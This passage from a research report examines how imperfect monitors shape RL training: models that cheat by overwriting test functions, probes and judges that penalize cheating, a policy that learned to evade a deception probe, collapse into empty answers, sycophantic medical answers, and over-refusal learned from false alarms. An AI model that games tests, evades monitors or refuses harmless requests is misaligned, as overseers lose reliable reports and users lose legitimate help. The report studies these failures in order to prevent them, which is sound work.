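| Probe trained on these cheats | 92% | about 6% | 0.87 | 13% | any |

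The model initially solved about 20% of the training problems. At that rate, a penalty of 3.0 was too small for the judge and far too small for the deception probe, so the inequality correctly predicts that most of those runs would fail.

It does not explain why the monitor with 70% accuracy did as well as it did. With that monitor, cheating earns 1.4 points and an honest attempt earns about 0.65, so the policy should have learned to cheat. Part of the reason may be that cheats are very rare at first and a weak incentive takes time to make them common. In the December experiments, no run with this monitor's penalty exceeded 20% cheating after 200 steps. The real monitors did no better than this one, even though it was wrong 30% of the time.

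Two real monitors with similar measured accuracy also led to different training results. Another judge, GLM 5.1, was 85% accurate before training, and its accuracy and J were both nearly the same as Qwen3 235B's. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

### The result on probes reversed

In December, the probe had been the best of the realistic monitors. When it was used as a penalty, cheating stayed at 0% in all three runs, even though the probe classified only 80% of the rollouts correctly during training. It did better than the simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, and the researchers wondered whether it was detecting early signs of cheating. But in the larger study, a penalty from a probe failed in most runs.

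The researchers trained the two probes on different data. The December probe's data contained examples of cheating on LeetCode problems, including the loophole that the policy would later find. The later probe's data contained general examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance, because a developer will not usually have examples of a loophole that nobody has found yet. The later probe caught only about half of the coding cheats. The architecture, the length of training and the number of runs also changed.

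The training material was probably the main cause. The larger study also included a probe trained on cheats from three earlier runs in the same environment, and this one suppressed cheating again. Its J was about 0.87, high enough for a penalty of 3.0 to work on most problems. The test was somewhat easier, because the model could already solve the problems in it 38% of the time.

Screening with perfect labels also looked weaker in the larger study. After three runs in December, it had looked almost as good as a penalty. In four of the larger study's ten runs, however, the model learned to cheat even though the monitor removed every cheat from the updates.

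The definition of cheating excluded correct programs that also replaced the test function, so these stayed in the batch and earned full reward. It also excluded programs that replaced the tests and then failed their own version. The habit of replacing the tests could therefore spread through outputs that the monitor correctly passed, with no penalty to discourage it. A model that had picked up this habit needed little further change to start cheating.

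In an environment with this loophole, a false alarm on a harmless test function also discourages the habit from which cheating develops. For their later experiments, the researchers deliberately combined screening with a monitor that flagged many programs with such functions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the developer values models that write their own tests.

### When the penalty dominates the reward

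Wong and colleagues measured monitor reward dominance, the average size of the monitor's penalty divided by the size of the remaining reward during the first 20 steps. For example, if the monitor flags 9.6% of programs, each flag subtracts 3.0 points, and the other rewards average 1.1 points, the ratio of the averages is about 0.26.

The measure covers the first 20 steps because cheating has not emerged by then. Almost every flag in that period must therefore be a false alarm, so the measure is in effect the size of the false-positive penalty relative to everything else the policy can earn.

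The researchers varied this dominance by changing the weight of the penalty, the threshold of the monitor and the form of the intervention. Greater dominance was associated with less cheating (correlation of −0.65). Penalties of 1.5 points, half the reward for a correct answer, did not reduce cheating. The inequality predicts this, because with L = 1.5 even a perfect monitor cannot deter cheating unless the model solves more than half of the problems.

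Lowering the threshold catches more cheats, but false alarms can rise much faster than detections. The researchers chose three thresholds for the deception probe, each intended to give a particular false-alarm rate on the probe's own data, then tested the probe on coding outputs. The last two columns are calculated from those rates and a penalty of 3.0.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Hit rate | Deterrence, L(h − f) | Average loss per honest program, Lf |
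|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 1.45 | 1.19 |

Moving from the middle setting to the loosest adds 0.2 points of deterrence and takes another 0.9 points from each honest program. In practice, the loosest setting suppressed cheating more than this small gain would suggest, perhaps because it also flagged the harmless and failed attempts to replace the tests.

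In one run at that setting, the monitor flagged about 60% of rollouts at first and almost none by step 400. The policy never cheated, so every flag was a false alarm. The monitor afterwards caught only 48% of a standard set of cheats, down from 89%, so false alarms alone seem to have taught the policy to avoid detection. A developer who looked only at the outputs and the falling number of flags would have judged the run a success.

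Very heavy penalties sometimes made the model unable to do the task. In the worst setting, the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score, with a maximum of 6.0 points, twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of these runs, the model ended up returning only wrong answers, such as a function that returned its input unchanged, a program that printed "Hello, world!", or nothing at all.

This failure began in groups where the monitor had penalized most programs, either for cheating or through false alarms. The monitor did not flag a few worthless responses in these groups. Those responses earned more reward than honest programs that failed their tests and were also penalized, so the update made them more common. In one run that the paper examines closely, nearly all the flags were false alarms. Around step 250, both the share of correct answers and the penalties fell to zero, leaving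 only the points for a valid program.

The second inequality applies here, with an empty answer as the blander alternative. The function that returned its input had a monitor score of 0.03, so at this weight it would lose 0.18 points and keep 0.32. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns an average of 1.1 points before the penalty, so it still earns more than the empty answer only if its average monitor score is below 0.13. This limit is easy to exceed because a proportional penalty lowers the reward of nearly every honest program.

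Such collapses were rare. The researchers counted 12 in 670 training runs, all in the coding environment, and two of those came from a different reward scheme that gave partial credit for passing some of the tests.

### Easier problems reduce the temptation

Training on easier problems reduces how much reward a model can gain by cheating. The researchers built three problem sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where cheating started an average of 70 steps later. Models trained on the easiest set also scored about 4 points higher on the same coding test problems. Doubling the training to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

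With a penalty of 3.0, a monitor needs a J of 0.80 on the hardest set and 0.62 and 0.51 on the other two. The Qwen3 235B judge had a J of 0.64 before training, which is high enough for those two sets but too low for the hardest.

The runs without a monitor need a different explanation, because on all three sets cheating earned more reward than trying. One explanation is how GRPO calculates advantages within a group. If a group of 16 programs contains one cheat and three correct programs, the cheat gets an advantage of +1.73. If it contains one cheat and seven correct programs, the cheat gets +1.00. When more programs are correct, a rare cheat is therefore reinforced less, and correct programs receive a larger share of the group's reinforcement.

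### Medical advice and biographies

In the medical environment, the model answered patients' questions, each accompanied by a leading question that suggested a diagnosis. An answer that agreed with a physician's earned 1.0 point. A wrong answer that agreed with the patient's suggestion earned 0.5, which imitates a grader that favors sycophantic answers.

A probe for flattery, set to a false-alarm rate of about 10%, caught only 18% of the bad answers, and its penalty did not reduce them. The researchers then loosened the threshold until the probe caught 75% of bad answers and flagged 48% of acceptable ones. They also replaced the hardest questions with easier ones and switched from a penalty to screening. The share of flattering answers fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

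A monitor that wrongly flags almost half of acceptable outputs can therefore be nearly harmless if a flag only removes the output from the update. But this experiment changed several things at once, and the easier questions may have offset some of the harm. The researchers measured whether answers agreed with a physician, so the result also doesn't show whether the screening made the model colder in tone or less willing to reassure.

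For the biographies, a more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier subjects, reduced padding with invented facts by 86.2 points. Checkers could support 32% of the claims, up from 11% for models trained without a monitor but below the 49% for models trained without the flawed weighting.

The probe did much worse. It caught 68% of invented facts on its own data but only about 30% of those that appeared in training, and the best version reduced padding by 9 points while flagging about a third of acceptable biographies. In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, listed for the ICML 2026 conference, Wong and colleagues reported that better-designed monitors cut reward hacking in the two new environments from between 70% and 100% to zero. In the November version, they claim only that some of the interventions returned reward hacking to its rates from before training.

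## Do false alarms teach models to refuse harmless requests?

False alarms probably teach models to refuse harmless requests, because a refusal is the one response that a safety grader almost never flags. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request because the request resembles a harmful one. Models also learn to over-refuse even when all their training labels are correct, and no published experiment seems to have measured how much each cause contributes.

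### When refusing earns more than helping

Suppose a developer trains a model on harmless questions about a sensitive subject. A helpful answer earns H points from a helpfulness grader, and a refusal earns R. A safety grader wrongly flags a share f of the helpful answers and subtracts L points for each flag. It never flags a refusal, which contains nothing harmful. By the earlier inequality for a useful behaviour and a blander one, refusing earns more if

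f > (H − R)/L

The table gives the false-alarm rate above which refusing earns more.

| Extra helpfulness reward for answering, H − R | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | never | 33% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 0 | any | any | any |

As with the harmless tests beside code, a low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate on one topic. Suppose a grader flags 40% of harmless answers about poisons and 3% of all others. If the penalty is 3 points and answering earns 1 extra point, the model gains by refusing questions about poisons and answering everything else. If the penalty is proportional to the grader's score, the average score replaces the false-alarm rate f, so the model can also gain by refusing where the grader gives harmless answers intermediate scores.

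The bottom row describes a developer who scores responses only for safety. Suppose 16 responses to a harmless question include 15 helpful answers and one refusal, and the grader wrongly flags three of the helpful answers. If each accepted response earns 1 point and each flagged one earns 0, GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of +0.48. The helpful answers average −0.03, so the update makes refusing a little more likely.

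*RLNVR* (2025) describes a model that avoided penalties in a similar way. Its developers penalized repetition, lack of variety, empty responses and other faults separately, and the combined penalties outweighed the usual reward of 0.1 to 0.8 points. The model stopped producing original text and repeated its prompts. The developers cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommended keeping combined penalties below half of the typical reward. Their figures don't support that exact limit, because the penalties could still total 0.85 points after the cut.

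### From 2023 to the present

In 2023, several chat models refused harmless requests because of single words such as "kill". A common test was to ask how to kill a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the model declines to help harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Most complaints were about Meta's Llama 2, but Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave a similar reply about Python processes.

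Lambert warns against blaming the training method alone for these refusals. Developers also gave the models standing instructions, added separate safety filters, and chose training data that reflected how cautious they wanted the models to be. Such refusals have since become less prominent.

Later tests of the Llama 2 models show how much a refusal rate depends on the questions. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that the seven-billion-parameter chat model answered 80% of the harmless questions in the XSTest benchmark but only 26% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, a set chosen because strong models tend to refuse its questions.

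Anthropic reports far lower rates for its recent models on its own test requests. According to the *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests and Opus 4 refused 0.05%, with margins of error about as large as the rates. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's model card, reports a rate of 0.23% for the later Opus 4.5. The refusals mainly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

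In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in July it placed Opus 5 among the recent models that over-refuse least. Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that it handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Many of the refusals users now see come from filters outside the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that classifiers screened every prompt to Fable 5 for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered instead, but most evaluators used the API and got an outright refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the older model, which includes correct flags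 as well as false alarms. The filters made fewer false alarms by the release of Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*. A false alarm from such a filter frustrates the user but does not change the model unless a developer later trains on the filter's outputs.

### Learning to refuse from correct labels

Models can learn to over-refuse without a grader. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models without prior safety training. The training data paired 20,000 ordinary instructions with normal responses and 1,000 toxic prompts with polite refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, but all three refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

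While training the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers tracked the total probability of a fixed list of refusals for three example prompts. For the ordinary prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", it reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. Ideally it would have stayed close to zero, though this is only one prompt and the model did not necessarily refuse it.

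Lu and colleagues attribute the spread of refusals to harmless prompts to similarity inside the model. Training on one prompt changes the response to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the two prompts affect the model's parameters. By this measure, toxic prompts and their harmless lookalikes were close from the start of training to the end, so learning to refuse the toxic prompts also made the model refuse more of the harmless ones.

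Their remedy, contrastive refinement, is an extra stage before safety training. The researchers use 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes to train the model so that its internal representations at a middle layer are similar within each group and different between groups. They keep the later layers fixed. Safety training then proceeds as usual, but training on one group has less effect on how the model treats the other.

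Chen and colleagues later compared contrastive refinement with ordinary fine-tuning on three other models. It raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard questions that the models answered by 3 to 7 percentage points. But it did better than ordinary fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons across five tests of over-refusal, and it scored lower in all six comparisons of safety. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their results suggest that the benefit depends on the model and the test.

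### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a harmful request that a model wrongly learns to associate with refusal. One example asks for help creating a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but the training example also pairs a refusal with "create a video" and "Can you help me". They call such harmless wording a refusal trigger. Toxicity filters can similarly learn to wrongly associate identity terms with toxicity.

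To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening a cabinet legally and securely. They then produced three more versions, each less like the original. The table shows the percentage of these harmless requests that two models refused before and after safety training.

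| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

The Llama 3 model did not have its usual safety training. In these runs, the harmless examples had four times the weight of the harmful ones. When the researchers trained only on harmful requests and refusals, the Llama 3 model refused at least 96% of the requests in every version, so it had probably learned to refuse almost anything.

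The researchers then turned the triggers into training data by pairing the harmless requests with helpful answers. They also tried the trigger requests in reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward that checked whether responses were harmful. The next table compares a run that used ordinary instructions as its harmless data with one that used the trigger requests.

| Share of requests, Llama 3 | Before safety training | Ordinary harmless data | Trigger data |
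|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| OR-Bench-Hard questions refused | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

With ordinary harmless data, the model refused almost every question in OR-Bench-Hard but no mathematics problems. The trigger data greatly reduced these refusals, but the model also refused fewer harmful requests. Both measurements could be slightly off because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

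The first of these runs comes close to showing that reinforcement learning can cause over-refusal without false alarms. Its harmless training data consisted of general instructions, few if any of which looked harmful, so the grader had little opportunity to flag helpful answers to harmless requests that looked harmful. If it had often flagged ordinary answers, refusals of mathematics and database questions should have risen too. The model probably applied what it had correctly learned about harmful requests to harmless ones. However, the researchers didn't report the grader's error rate, and some requests in the harmful set may have been acceptable.

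### Why correct refusals spread

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues examined why this happens even when the training data include harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. They fine-tuned three models, without a grader or penalty, on 500 examples: 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests and 100 lookalikes. They measured gradients, the changes to the model's parameters that training on each example would produce.

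For a harmless lookalike, let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. After one small training step on harmful requests,

change in m ≈ η × (overlap with the refusal gradient − overlap with the helpful gradient)

Here η is the learning rate, and each overlap is the dot product between the average gradient for harmful requests and the gradient for one of the two responses to the lookalike. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first overlap was larger, so training the model to refuse a harmful request also made it more likely to refuse the harmless lookalike. The gradients for harmful requests were also very similar to one another, so their effects accumulated, while the gradients for lookalikes pointed in more varied directions.

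The researchers' method, GOAL, removes the part of each lookalike's gradient that lies along the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. It also trains the model to represent lookalikes and harmful requests differently. The table gives the percentage of OR-Bench-Hard questions that each model answered.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 62.3 | 58.1 | 70.1 |
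| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.5 | 66.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20.0 | 59.0 | 73.0 |

The Gemma result is the most direct evidence here that over-refusal doesn't imply false alarms. Fine-tuning on helpful answers to lookalikes made the model refuse more of these questions, although it refused fewer on three of the other four tests. The same data removed much of the over-refusal in the Llama models, but even GOAL left about a quarter of the questions unanswered.

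All three models had already received safety training, so this study cannot show what caused their original over-refusal, though false alarms may have contributed. Lu and colleagues' experiment is more informative on that point because it started with models that had no safety training.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The subjects on which a model over-refuses are not enough to identify the cause. Over-generalisation should make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a safety grader is also most likely to make false alarms on those requests.

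An experiment could separate the causes by planting false alarms on a subject unrelated to harm, such as gardening. Researchers would train copies of one model in four ways, with the same helpfulness reward and human-checked labels, then count how often each copy refuses new harmless requests.

| Training prompts | Accurate safety grader | Grader that also flags answers about gardening |
|---|---|---|
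| Harmful and harmless | Effect of over-generalisation | Both effects together |
| Harmless only | Baseline | Effect of false alarms |

A rise in gardening refusals in the right-hand column would have to come from the planted false alarms, and a rise in lookalike refusals in the top left-hand cell from correct penalties. Varying the false-alarm rate would also test the inequality, under which refusals of gardening questions should start to spread once f exceeds (H − R)/L. A second version could plant the false alarms on lookalike requests to test whether the two causes reinforce each other.

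No published study appears to have run this experiment with a safety grader. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, which used the same logic, a model abandoned English to avoid planted false alarms. But refusals earned no reward in those runs, so they could not test whether a model would refuse in order to avoid them. The argument that false alarms cause over-refusal is therefore based on the reward calculation and on models' behaviour in other tasks.

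### Rewards that make refusing costly

Developers can discourage unnecessary refusals whichever cause is responsible. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) described an early method from OpenAI. The researchers had found that vague instructions to human raters could produce overcautious or judgmental models. Their replacement sorted requests by whether they called for a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or a full answer. A grader model then checked whether short statements about each response were true, such as that it apologised, refused or criticised the user. The method added a weighted sum of the results to the ordinary helpfulness reward. If a request called for a full answer, refusals ranked in the lowest tier of responses.

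The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so training on the human ratings had apparently reduced usefulness more than it improved safety. The quality of the grader mattered a great deal, and the largest grader model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly while the smallest judged only 43.8% correctly.

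These rules still depend on a classifier sorting the request correctly. If it puts a harmless request in a forbidden category, a refusal earns the highest reward.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, moved the safety judgement from the request to the answer. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. One grader scores the response's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, on the same scale. The reward is

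r = h × s

A refusal that gives reasons and offers safe alternatives can earn some helpfulness credit, but a bare refusal earns little. If a full answer has helpfulness h = 0.9 and the safety grader wrongly gives it s = 0 with probability f, its average reward is 0.9(1 − f). A bare refusal with h = 0.1 earns more only if f exceeds 89%. If a false alarm instead subtracted 3 points, the bare refusal would earn more once f exceeded 27%. Multiplying the scores protects helpful answers because a false alarm can take away only the reward the answer would have earned.

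A polite redirection with h = 0.5 earns more reward than the full answer once the false-alarm rate exceeds 44%. Under this reward, false alarms are therefore more likely to teach a model to give vague or partial answers than to refuse outright. A test that counts only refusals would miss this change.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with this reward and one with refusal training. Human reviewers compared their responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the reward-trained model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the reward-trained model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. In a larger automatic evaluation, the reward-trained model's helpfulness was higher by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts,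 but only slightly higher for harmless ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from better refusals, so these results are weaker evidence that the method fixes over-refusal.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. The older o3 model answered in full, while GPT-5 withheld the numbers and suggested professional standards and the manufacturer's data. GPT-5's answer is safer if the user means harm, but it would be less helpful to a licensed pyrotechnician.

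Other developers add an explicit penalty for refusing harmless requests. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when safety and over-refusal had about equal weight, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers gave safety far more weight. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead rewards the model for reasoning that a request that only looks harmful is safe and then answering it usefully. The grader can also need correcting, so *RM-OPD* (2026) instructs its judge model that refusing is not automatically safer and that refusing a harmless request is a real failure.

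*AUDITPLAN* (2026) makes the model write a plan before it answers, so that it isn't rewarded for a reply that is cautious only by luck. A safe answer earns 2 points after a correct plan and loses 0.5 after a wrong one, which discourages blanket refusal. But under the base reward, an unsafe answer after a wrong but well-formed plan scores 0, which is higher than the score for a safe one.

Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that many models refuse without properly considering what a request might mean. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, to explore harmful readings of a request in its private reasoning and still give a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the model earns up to 0.3 points for harmful reasoning and also earns points for a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it earns points only for helpfulness.

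When the researchers added the two rewards into one score for the whole output, the reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. They then calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, which limited both problems.

The researchers summarised safety under attack and willingness to answer harmless lookalikes in one score, where 1 is perfect. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on the final answer and 0.910 for the version with a single combined score. The score is a quadratic mean, √((a² + b²)/2), which favours lopsided results, so a model that refused everything would still get 0.71. They also merged four training runs into one model for each method, so the comparison gives little idea of how much the results vary by chance.

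SEAR builds on *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which found that separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts gave a better balance than one reward for both. The safety grader then does not score answers to harmless prompts, so its false alarms cannot penalise them. This requires sorting the prompts first, and if a harmless prompt ends up in the harmful set, the model gets no credit for a helpful answer, so any false alarm makes refusing the better choice.

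## Which languages, dialects and subjects lose most?

Within English, the best-documented losses affect African-American English and text that mentions minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The ranking across languages is not fixed. For example, one answer checker rejected correct answers most often in Japanese for one model and in English for two others.

An average false-alarm rate can hide such differences. Suppose a monitor flags 4% of acceptable outputs from a majority group and 14% from a minority that makes up a tenth of the data. The average is

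0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 3.6% + 1.4% = 5%

The minority produces 10% of the acceptable outputs but 28% of the false alarms. A smaller group can have an even higher false-positive rate without raising the average much. If a group made up 1% of the data, the monitor could flag every one of its outputs and the average rate would still be just under 5%.

With a penalty of 3.0 points per flag, acceptable outputs lose an average of 0.42 points in the minority's style and 0.12 in the majority's. If the model can give the same answer in either style, training favours the majority's style unless the minority's earns at least 0.3 points more before penalties.

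Finding a gap in error rates between groups takes many test cases. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten groups that all had the same 10% error rate. With 100 cases per group, the best and worst groups differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance. Detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher takes about 200 cases per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800.

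### From labels to classifier to model

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why these labels mislead a classifier. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake its harmless phrases for toxic ones. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so words for those groups are overrepresented in toxic examples even when the labels are right.

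Classifiers can learn from biased labels to treat a dialect or particular words as evidence of toxicity. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and others in which models trained on labels from annotators marked tweets in African-American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in, so part of the bias came from the labelling. In a later test, four models flagged most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs but almost no harmless swearing, probably because harmless swearing is common in the training data.

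If a developer uses this classifier to filter training text or to steer a model's output, the model produces less of the dialect and fewer of the identity words, as well as less abuse.

### The first demonstrations

Xu and colleagues showed this with GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model. They tried four ways to make it less toxic. They trained it further on harmless comments, steered it away from toxic words as it generated text with either PPLM or GeDi, or generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic.

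Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so it is higher when the model predicts text less well. Detoxifying a model with PPLM multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream American English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Before any detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on mainstream versions of the same tweets. Increasing the strength of GeDi, another detoxification method, raised that ratio to almost 400.

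Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with the original GPT-2's. The detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English, and quality fell most on topic. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect may judge its fluency badly, but they could more easily see when a model changed the subject.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering training data in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing pages that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The strictest threshold left 22% of the pages.

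The researchers measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Filtering raised it for every group, but most for marginalised ones. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, while the filtered models predicted text about the women less well. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. On tweets, the unfiltered model's loss was already higher for African-American English (5.53) than for mainstream English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

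Loss can understate this kind of damage. Suppose a filter on a model's outputs accepts everything except texts about female actors, of which it accepts only 1%. Those texts become 100 times rarer relative to the rest. But Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, then for a document of n tokens

rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε)/n

The filter multiplies the document's probability by at least ε, so with ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is only 0.046 per token.

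### When people checked the scores

Welbl and colleagues also asked at least three people to rate each of 300 continuations per model. For the unfiltered model, Perspective's scores roughly tracked the share of raters who called a text toxic. After strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false alarms. Precision fell as toxic outputs became rare, as in the earlier table of flags. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations, 30.2% of those scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

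The researchers then used tweets as prompts. In the next table, the classifier's measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic. The human measure is the average rating, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The two scales differ, so only the gaps between dialects are comparable.

| Model and measure | African-American English prompts | Mainstream English prompts |
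|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, classifier | 72% | 59% |
| Strictest filter, classifier | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered, human raters | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter, human raters | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The average human ratings are each based on 100 continuations and have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could miss a small difference. But they don't support the classifier scores, which suggest that the model writes more toxic text after prompts in African-American English. A developer who kept filtering to close the gap in classifier scores might mostly remove harmless text.

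Neither study used reinforcement learning. Filtering data is closer to screening than to a penalty, but it still made the model worse at some kinds of language.

The same bias appears in newer filters. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and found that 13 were more likely to remove African-American English than mainstream English. By their counts, C4's list of blocked words removes 37% of the documents in African-American English and about 8% of all documents. Some of those removals were justified, since native speakers judged more of the text inappropriate or stereotyped before blocking than after. The counts are also rough, because native speakers found no features of the dialect in most of the documents that the researchers' classifier had labelled as African-American English.

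### Reward models

Reward models can carry a similar bias into reinforcement learning. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The researchers used hand-written rules to translate the prompts and replies into African-American English. All 17 models picked the preferred reply less often on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

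The models also scored the translated replies lower. This may partly reflect awkward translation, because on tweets and speech from real speakers, six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred African-American English and two showed no clear preference.

In another test by Mire and colleagues, the prompt was in African-American English, and all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English above the same reply in the dialect. This result matters more for training, because under GRPO a reward model like these would train the policy to answer in mainstream English. Whether that is a mistake depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African-American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

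*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found no uniform penalty in ten later reward models. Yang wrote each reasoning problem in each dialect and paired every version with the same correct answer. Eight models showed a significant preference, but it was small and its direction changed with the task. On average, the models favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African-American English for logic and planning. These preferences may do little harm under GRPO, because the dialect was in the question, and deducting the same amount from every reply to a question leaves the advantages unchanged.

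A reward model can score well on a general test and still have such biases, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Tests of the same bias can also give conflicting results. Of five models the study examined closely, the one that looked least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

### Safety filters err in different directions

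*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. A language model translated 4,616 harmful and harmless requests into five other varieties of English. The table gives the results for NSFW-T, an open-source filter, with J calculated from its two rates.

| Variety of English | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 0.56 |
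| African-American | 88.1% | 32.4% | 0.56 |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 0.32 |
| Singaporean | 74.1% | 21.3% | 0.53 |
| Indian | 69.4% | 15.7% | 0.54 |
| Jamaican | 73.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the extra false alarms, because typing errors that changed the text's numerical representation by the same amount as dialect barely raised the false-alarm rate. OpenAI's moderation filter made almost no false alarms in any dialect, but it caught only 26.9% of harmful requests in African-American English and 30.0% in standard English.

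Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds moderation systems, compared five open systems in 11 languages. They tested the systems on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and on hateful sentences without slurs or swearing, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. Some of the systems are also designed for a different task, screening requests to chatbots. These are the results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in four of the languages.

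| Language | Hateful sentences caught | Harmless sentences flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4% | 26.2% | 0.65 |
| Polish | 81.4% | 31.1% | 0.50 |
| Arabic | 36.6% | 28.7% | 0.08 |
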